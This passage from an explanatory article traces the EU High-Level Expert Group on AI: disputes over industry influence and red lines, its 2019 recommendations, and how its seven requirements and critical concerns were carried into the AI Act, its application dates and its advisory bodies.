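Thibault Weber of the European Trade Union Confederation told EUobserver that the process was not democratic and that nobody knew the selection criteria. The Commission had published criteria in its call for applications, so his second complaint holds only for how officials applied them. His organisation got a seat after one of its member unions gave up its own. Daniel Leufer said that the digital-rights group Access Now had pushed for regulation and red lines from within the expert group.

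The EUobserver also reported that at least nine of the academics and civil-society members belonged to institutions with funding ties to large technology companies. Floridi's laboratory at Oxford received money from Google and Microsoft, and Andrea Renda held a Google-funded chair at the College of Europe. Both denied that the funding influenced their work, and Renda added that Google had no part in selecting him. Mohamed Abdalla, a researcher at the University of Toronto, argues that money can have an influence without changing anyone's mind, because critics of the industry are less likely to apply for such posts. That could tilt a panel even if every member is sincere. However, Access Now also takes money from technology companies, and it still argued for red lines.

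Outside the group, Molavi (2019) raised similar objections in a law journal, questioning the group's diversity, arguing for effective red lines and finding the Guidelines weak on enforcement. Molavi also warned of "ethics shopping", in which companies move to places with lower ethical standards.

### The case for the defence

Smuha answers that critics who wanted binding rules blamed the group for a mandate that the Commission had set. This defends the members against one accusation, but it doesn't refute Metzinger's argument, because he accused politicians as well as companies of staging ethical debates in place of regulation.

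The group had already written in the December draft that the Guidelines were no substitute for regulation and did not aim to deter it. It left the question of regulation to the Recommendations. Some commenters still feared that the draft could encourage ethics washing by mixing law and ethics, and the legal task force had the job of removing that risk.

Besides separating "lawful" from "ethical", the task force clarified the status of fundamental rights, which the draft had treated sometimes as moral claims and sometimes as rights that a court can enforce. A company that reads non-discrimination as one ethical value among several may weigh it against profit, but it cannot do so if non-discrimination is a legal duty. The revised text also stresses that many of the principles are already in binding law.

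Bonefeld-Dahl defended the group as diverse and its work as balanced. She told Wired that Europe had to avoid misuse of AI without stopping innovation and welfare. Defenders can also point out that every member signed the Guidelines, including Metzinger, but a member may sign a mostly good document even after losing an argument over it.

### Did industry shape the wording?

Industry very probably weakened the Guidelines on red lines. Two members from different organisations say that industry pushed the term out, and the documents show that it disappeared in the weeks before the draft was published. The chief lobbyist they name did not deny it when asked. However, the deliberations were confidential, and the reported ultimatum comes from Metzinger alone. Some academics may also have disliked red lines for their own reasons.

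Industry did not act as a bloc or get everything it wanted. Bergmann, who helped write the red lines, worked for a large online retailer. When Google's representative, Jacob Uszkoreit, proposed copying a passage from the company's ethics guidelines, other members refused, according to EUobserver's sources. Sabine Köszegi, a professor in Vienna, said that the text was fine but that Google's conduct made people angry.

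Leaving red lines out of the Guidelines was mainly a political loss, since a voluntary document can't prohibit anything. Including them would have shown legislators that company representatives, who made up half the group, could accept a list of forbidden uses. Metzinger thought that Europe had missed a chance to set an example like the one it set with its data-protection law.

### Did the exercise delay law?

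The clearest sign of delay is that the group paused its discussion of regulation from November 2018. Klöver and Fanta thought this suited DIGITALEUROPE, which saw little need for stricter laws. The pause had little effect on the timetable. The Recommendations were due in May 2019 and came out on 26 June, and they called for exploring binding rules for the critical concerns.

The case that the group delayed legislation would be stronger if the Commission had shelved a bill while it waited for its experts, but neither Metzinger nor Pachl pointed to one in their interviews. Smuha notes that many EU laws already applied to AI, that the Commission was speeding up its review of several of them, and that nobody had declared a pause on new ones. In the summer of 2019, the incoming Commission president, Ursula von der Leyen, promised to propose AI legislation within her first hundred days. She missed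 that deadline, but in April 2021 the Commission proposed a law that included prohibitions. The proposal might have come sooner without the group, but it is at least as likely that the group's work gave officials something to build on.

Metzinger's later criticism is hard to reconcile with the idea of delay. In April 2020, he and Mark Coeckelbergh, another philosopher in the group, reviewed the Commission's White Paper on AI in *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics*, published in Tagesspiegel Background. They welcomed its plan to check AI systems before sale as its strongest proposal, but attacked it for omitting autonomous weapons. They concluded that the group's few ethicists had been "nothing but a fig leaf", but also complained that the Commission had published too soon, without waiting for the experts' final results.

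## How much of the group's work became EU law?

The expert group gave its advice on legislation in a separate document, the Policy and Investment Recommendations of 26 June 2019. The AI Act now requires many of the safeguards suggested there. But the Act's legal mechanisms came from product-safety law, and its rules on the most powerful models address a problem the group had mostly left aside.

### What the group recommended

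The AI HLEG's *Policy and Investment Recommendations for Trustworthy AI* contains 33 recommendations and has eight parts. Four cover the areas where AI should bring benefits: society at large, companies, the public sector and research. The other four cover data and infrastructure, skills, regulation, and funding. Many recommendations contain several proposals, and ALLAI, an organisation whose founders sat in the group, puts the total at over a hundred in its summary of the same title.

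Much of the document is about investment. *An EU Approach to AI* (Ní Cheallacháin, 2019) lists a new European Transition Fund, use of the InvestEU programme, and more money for retraining workers through the European Globalisation Adjustment Fund. The group focused particularly on small and medium-sized firms, which account for 56 per cent of Europe's turnover. According to Inside Privacy's *Two new developments from the EU High Level Working Group on AI* (2019), the group also suggested that companies working for public bodies hand back data of general public interest, and that individuals be able to donate their data for specific purposes.

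The group went further than in the Guidelines on the uses of AI that worried it. It called for a ban on mass-scale scoring of individuals and asked governments to refrain from disproportionate and mass surveillance. It also wanted them to counter commercial surveillance, and to monitor and restrict autonomous weapons. JURIST's *EU policy experts recommending limiting AI surveillance* (2019) describes a "mandatory self-identification" rule, under which deployers would have to disclose that a system is not human. The group also revived the term "red lines", which policymakers were to define with stakeholders.

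The group wanted new rules to be proportionate to risk, with "risk classes" and a precautionary approach to especially risky systems. It preferred broad principles to prescriptive regulation, which it feared would hold back innovation, and it wanted the EU to review its existing laws first. For systems that could significantly affect human lives, however, it asked legislators to consider four obligations:

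- an assessment of whether the system is trustworthy
- traceability, meaning records that show how the system reached a result
- auditability, so that someone else can examine the system
- oversight before the system goes into use

The group asked legislators only to "consider" these obligations, so a government could have followed the advice and still decided against a law.

### Critics on both sides

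Fanny Hidvegi of Access Now, a member of the group, wanted "clarity on safeguards, red lines, and enforcement mechanisms". Her organisation complained in *European Union more big words on AI but where are the actions* that the overriding aim was to get as much AI into use as quickly as possible. It welcomed the proposed ban on citizen scoring, but a news report on its site, *EU should ban AI-powered citizen scoring and mass surveillance, say experts*, points out that it was unclear whether the ban would cover insurers, lenders and social media platforms.

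The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, objected from the opposite direction. Chivot (2019), in *EU AI Recommendations Err By Doubling Down on Ethics*, welcomed the proposals on talent, research and regulatory sandboxes (supervised settings where companies test new products), but thought the group had missed a chance to call for reform of the EU's data-protection law. The group had raised the issue in a limited form, asking whether the law was too rigid about researchers' access to public data and whether it protected people too little by leaving non-personal data out of its transparency rules.

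The most developed academic critique came from Michael Veale, a lecturer in digital policy at University College London. In *A Critical Take on the Policy Recommendations*, Veale (2020) found significant deficits in how the group framed the problem and whose expertise it drew on. He also argued that it failed to acknowledge the power and infrastructure behind modern information economies. This complaint differs from Metzinger's because even strict rules for each AI system would do little about a company that controls the data, devices and networks on which everyone else's systems depend.

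The Recommendations partly address Veale's objection, since the group asked competition authorities to consider data advantages when they assess market power. But this was one of more than a hundred proposals, and the legal safeguards the group suggested apply mainly to individual systems. The AI Act also focuses on individual systems, so the objection applies to much of that law too.

### From endorsement to a bill

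The European Commission endorsed part of the group's work before the Recommendations came out. In its Communication of 8 April 2019, it supported all seven requirements and encouraged organisations to apply them, but its endorsement did not cover the critical concerns. It noted that the Guidelines created no new legal obligations. It also wanted supervision to be stricter where the possible harm was greater.

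Von der Leyen shifted the discussion from voluntary guidance to law that summer by promising legislation on AI. Digital Watch's *EU Commission president announces legislation on ethical implications of AI* quotes her commitment to "a coordinated European approach on the human and ethical implications" of AI. In her first hundred days, however, the Commission produced only a White Paper, a consultation document that sets out options for a law.

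The European Commission's *White Paper On Artificial Intelligence* (2020) proposed a regulatory framework "on top of" the non-binding Guidelines. High-risk systems would have to meet requirements on training data, record-keeping, information for users, robustness and human oversight, all of which have counterparts in the Guidelines. A leaked draft had suggested a moratorium of up to five years on facial recognition in public places, but the Commission dropped the idea and called for a public debate instead. Veale told MIT Technology Review that the change didn't surprise him because the Commission often takes extreme positions in early drafts as a tactic.

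Metzinger and Coeckelbergh complained in Tagesspiegel Background that nobody had sent the White Paper to the group, whose members read about it in the press. They also said the Commission had ignored most of the group's detailed proposals, including 720 professorships in AI ethics, one for every major European university.

Their main substantive objection was to how the Commission identified high-risk AI. A system would normally qualify only if both its sector and its use were risky. They thought this test was too crude because software moves easily between sectors and its risks change over time. They also suspected that the Commission wanted to be strict with health and transport while leaving much of the private sector alone.

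The two philosophers were right about the professorships and the lack of consultation, but they overstated their case by saying the proposed requirements were "ignored". When the Commission presented the AI Act on 21 April 2021, it wrote that the minimum requirements for high-risk systems derived from the Guidelines. It described the bill as combining "principle-based requirements" with risk-based regulation. It had also replaced the sector test with a list of specific uses, including hiring and credit scoring by private companies.

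The Commission had a motive to stress that it had consulted experts, so its statement alone doesn't prove that the Guidelines shaped the bill. The overlap in content between the two is better evidence.

### The seven requirements in the final Act

The AI Act prohibits a few practices, regulates high-risk systems in detail, requires disclosures for some other systems and leaves the rest largely unregulated. High-risk systems include safety components of products such as medical devices and lifts, and systems for listed uses in areas such as education, employment, credit, policing and migration. Most of the seven requirements are binding only for these high-risk systems.

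| Requirement | Binding for high-risk systems | Voluntary or absent |
|---|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | People must be able to oversee, override and stop the system (Article 14). Deployers must give this job to competent staff (Article 26). | There is no general duty to strengthen people's agency. |
| Technical robustness and safety | Providers must manage risks (Article 9), and ensure accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity (Article 15). | There are no general numerical thresholds for accuracy. |
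| Privacy and data governance | Training, validation and test data must meet quality criteria (Article 10). | The Act leaves privacy mainly to data-protection law, which is binding. |
| Transparency | Providers must supply documentation, logging and instructions (Articles 11 to 13). People can ask for an explanation of some decisions (Article 86). | Most other systems have no such duties, apart from disclosure in certain cases (Article 50). |
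| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Providers must look for bias in data (Article 10) and make systems accessible (Article 16). Some deployers must assess the effect on fundamental rights (Article 27). | Diverse design teams and the involvement of stakeholders are voluntary (Article 95). |
| Societal and environmental well-being | There is no general duty. | Environmental measures are voluntary (Article 95), and most of the wider social concerns are absent. |
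| Accountability | Providers need a quality-management system (Article 17) and a conformity assessment (Article 43). Anyone can complain to an authority (Article 85). | The Act gives no right to compensation. |

Parts of six requirements are therefore binding. The seventh, on societal and environmental well-being, is almost entirely voluntary, because it is much harder to write a product standard for a system's effect on democracy or future generations than for logs and test reports that an inspector can ask to see. The Act does address one part of this by treating systems meant to influence elections or voters as high-risk.

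The four obligations in the Recommendations also largely became law through the AI Act. Logging provides traceability, authorities can demand the documentation they need for an audit, and a conformity assessment takes place before a system goes on the market. The closest match to the trustworthiness assessment is the fundamental-rights assessment in Article 27, but only public bodies, private providers of public services, and deployers of certain credit and insurance systems have to carry it out.

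Self-assessment also became law, in a stricter form. For most of the listed uses, providers check their own systems, much as they would with ALTAI. But they must also sign a declaration and keep the evidence for ten years, and they risk a fine if an authority finds that they were wrong.

Redress is weaker than the group wanted. The Commission proposed a separate directive on AI liability in 2022 but withdrew it in 2025, so people harmed by an AI system have to rely on national law and the EU's general rules on defective products.

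### The critical concerns in the final Act

Legislators banned parts of two of the four present-day concerns in the Guidelines, made a third into a disclosure duty and left out the fourth:

- **Identification without consent:** Article 5 prohibits the police from using live facial recognition and other remote biometric identification in public places. There are exceptions for finding victims of certain crimes, preventing an imminent threat such as a terrorist attack, and locating suspects in serious cases. The Act also bans the untargeted scraping of facial images from the internet or CCTV to build databases.
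- **Covert AI:** under Article 50, providers must design systems that interact with people so that they know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. Deployers must also disclose deepfakes.
- **Citizen scoring:** Article 5 bans scoring people on their social behaviour or personality if it leads to unjustified or disproportionate treatment, or to harm in an unrelated context.
- **Lethal autonomous weapons:** Article 2 excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes.

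The AI Act's ban on social scoring is closer to the group's text than to the Commission's bill. The bill banned scoring only by public authorities, but the final Act also bans it by companies, which the group had added to its own warning in April 2019. Lenders can still use ordinary credit scoring, which the Act classifies as high-risk.

Scottish Legal News' *European report raises 'critical concerns' over AI* reports that the group wanted clear distinctions between identifying and tracking people, and between targeted and mass surveillance. The Act's rules on identification instead depend heavily on timing. Police who search recorded footage after the event are using a high-risk system, which is legal under conditions, while a live search is prohibited unless an exception applies.

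In *How the EU can achieve legally trustworthy AI*, Smuha et al. (2021) called the list of prohibitions in the Commission's bill incomplete. They asked for stronger protection against scoring and biometric identification, and for a ban on emotion recognition. Parliament and the member states later banned emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety reasons.

The exclusion of weapons is weak evidence that legislators rejected the group's view, because national security remains each member state's responsibility under the EU Treaties, and an internal-market law would have been an unlikely place for an arms ban.

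### Why the requirements became "principles"

The Act refers to the Guidelines by name in its recitals, the numbered explanations before the articles. Recitals help courts interpret a law but don't create duties by themselves. *Recital 7* (Mishcon de Reya) states that rules for high-risk systems should take the Guidelines into account. *Recital 27* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) lists all seven requirements but calls them "non-binding ethical principles". The Guidelines use "principles" for the four more general ideas from which the group derived the requirements.

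The Act probably calls the group's seven requirements "principles" to prevent confusion, because it uses "requirements" for the legal conditions that high-risk systems must meet. The change also lowers the status of the group's list. The recital encourages organisations to use the seven principles when designing AI models and drafting codes of conduct, and Article 95 names EU ethical guidelines as possible material for voluntary codes.

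Parliament had tried to give the list more force. In June 2023 it voted for an article requiring everyone developing or using any AI system to make their "best efforts" to follow six general principles, which were all the group's requirements except accountability. The duty would have covered low-risk systems, but "best efforts" is hard to enforce, and the article was dropped in negotiations with the member states.

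Mantelero (2025), in *The AI Act*, considers the absence of such principles from the core of the law a weakness of its mainly risk-based approach. A general duty would have given courts a rule to apply to harmful uses that legislators had not listed, but companies would have had to guess what fairness or well-being meant for an ordinary spam filter.

### What came from elsewhere

The Act works largely like a product-safety law. As Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 64* shows, its requirements for high-risk systems build on the New Legislative Framework, a set of EU rules from 2008 for products such as machinery and toys. Under this framework, legislators set essential requirements, standards bodies work out the technical details, and manufacturers show that they comply before adding the CE mark. The Guidelines supplied many of the topics the Act regulates, but the 2008 framework determined how companies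 must prove compliance.

The expert group shares credit for the Act's risk classes with other advocates. Germany's Data Ethics Commission proposed a five-level scheme in October 2019, and the European Commission cited it in the White Paper.

Legislators also did not use the group's definition of AI. According to Springlex (2024), the Act defines an AI system as a machine-based system that operates with some autonomy and "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs". This matches, almost word for word, a definition revised in 2023 by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. The group's definition could include systems that merely execute rules written by people, but recital 12 of the Act excludes them.

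The group and the OECD influenced each other. The OECD adopted its AI principles in May 2019, a month after the Guidelines were published, and also used the term "trustworthy AI". Several experts sat in both groups, and the Commission took part in the OECD's work, so the similarity may come from shared members as much as from the Guidelines. Forty-two countries adopted the OECD principles, which are more abstract than the Guidelines and have no checklist.

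### The return of long-term risk

The dispute over general AI ended with a short paragraph and a footnote in the Guidelines. The Commission's 2021 bill had no separate rules for general-purpose models, which can perform many tasks and which other companies build into their products. Legislators later added a chapter on these models. Cole (2024), in *AI Regulation and Governance*, attributes the addition to the release of ChatGPT in 2022.

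All providers of these models must write technical documentation and have a policy on copyright, with some exceptions for open-source models. Providers of models with "systemic risk" have stricter duties. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this category if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Its provider must reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, protect the model against theft or attack, and test it, including by trying to make it misbehave.

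Recital 110 of the Act mentions problems of control and alignment with human intent, and models that copy themselves or train other models. Some of this language is close to the draft's deleted footnote on self-improving AI.

The July 2025 code of practice gives providers a voluntary way to show that they comply. Independent experts drafted it with input from over a thousand stakeholders. Its safety chapter names four systemic risks that providers of the most capable models must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control.

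Metzinger could reasonably feel vindicated by the new rules on loss of control, as could Häggström, who had helped him from outside the group. But there is little sign that their arguments led to these rules. Legislators were responding to products that did not exist in 2019. The Act has no specific rules for the group's other two long-term examples, artificial consciousness and artificial moral agents.

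### What applies in December 2026

The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but its duties start at different times:

| Duties | Start date |
|---|---|
| Prohibited practices | 2 February 2025 |
| General-purpose models | 2 August 2025, with Commission enforcement from 2 August 2026 |
| Disclosure under Article 50 | 2 August 2026, with a short transition for marking the output of existing systems |
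| High-risk systems for listed uses | 2 December 2027, instead of 2 August 2026 |
| High-risk systems in regulated products | 2 August 2028, instead of 2 August 2027 |

The later dates for high-risk systems come from amendments that the Commission proposed in November 2025, when technical standards were running late. Negotiators for Parliament and the member states agreed on the dates in May 2026. The bans and disclosure duties that correspond to the critical concerns already apply, but most of the binding rules that correspond to the seven requirements do not yet apply.

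### Who advises on AI now

The expert group combined stakeholders and independent specialists in one body. The AI Act divides this work among three bodies. VdA's *AI Act User Friendly Version* places them alongside the AI Office, the Commission's department for AI.

The AI Board has one representative from each member state and helps coordinate how national authorities apply the law. Governments had no seats in the expert group.

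Companies and civil society have seats in the advisory forum. The Commission appoints its members but must balance commercial and non-commercial interests, and large and smaller companies. The call for the expert group contained no such rule, and business got about half the seats. The forum elects its two co-chairs, whereas a Commission official announced the expert group's chair at the group's first meeting.

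The scientific panel has up to 60 experts, who must be independent of any provider of AI systems or general-purpose models and must publish a declaration of interests. In the expert group, only people appointed in a personal capacity had to be free of conflicts, so an employee could openly represent Google or SAP. Unlike the 52 experts, the panel can send the AI Office a formal alert if it suspects that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk, and the Commission can then investigate the provider.
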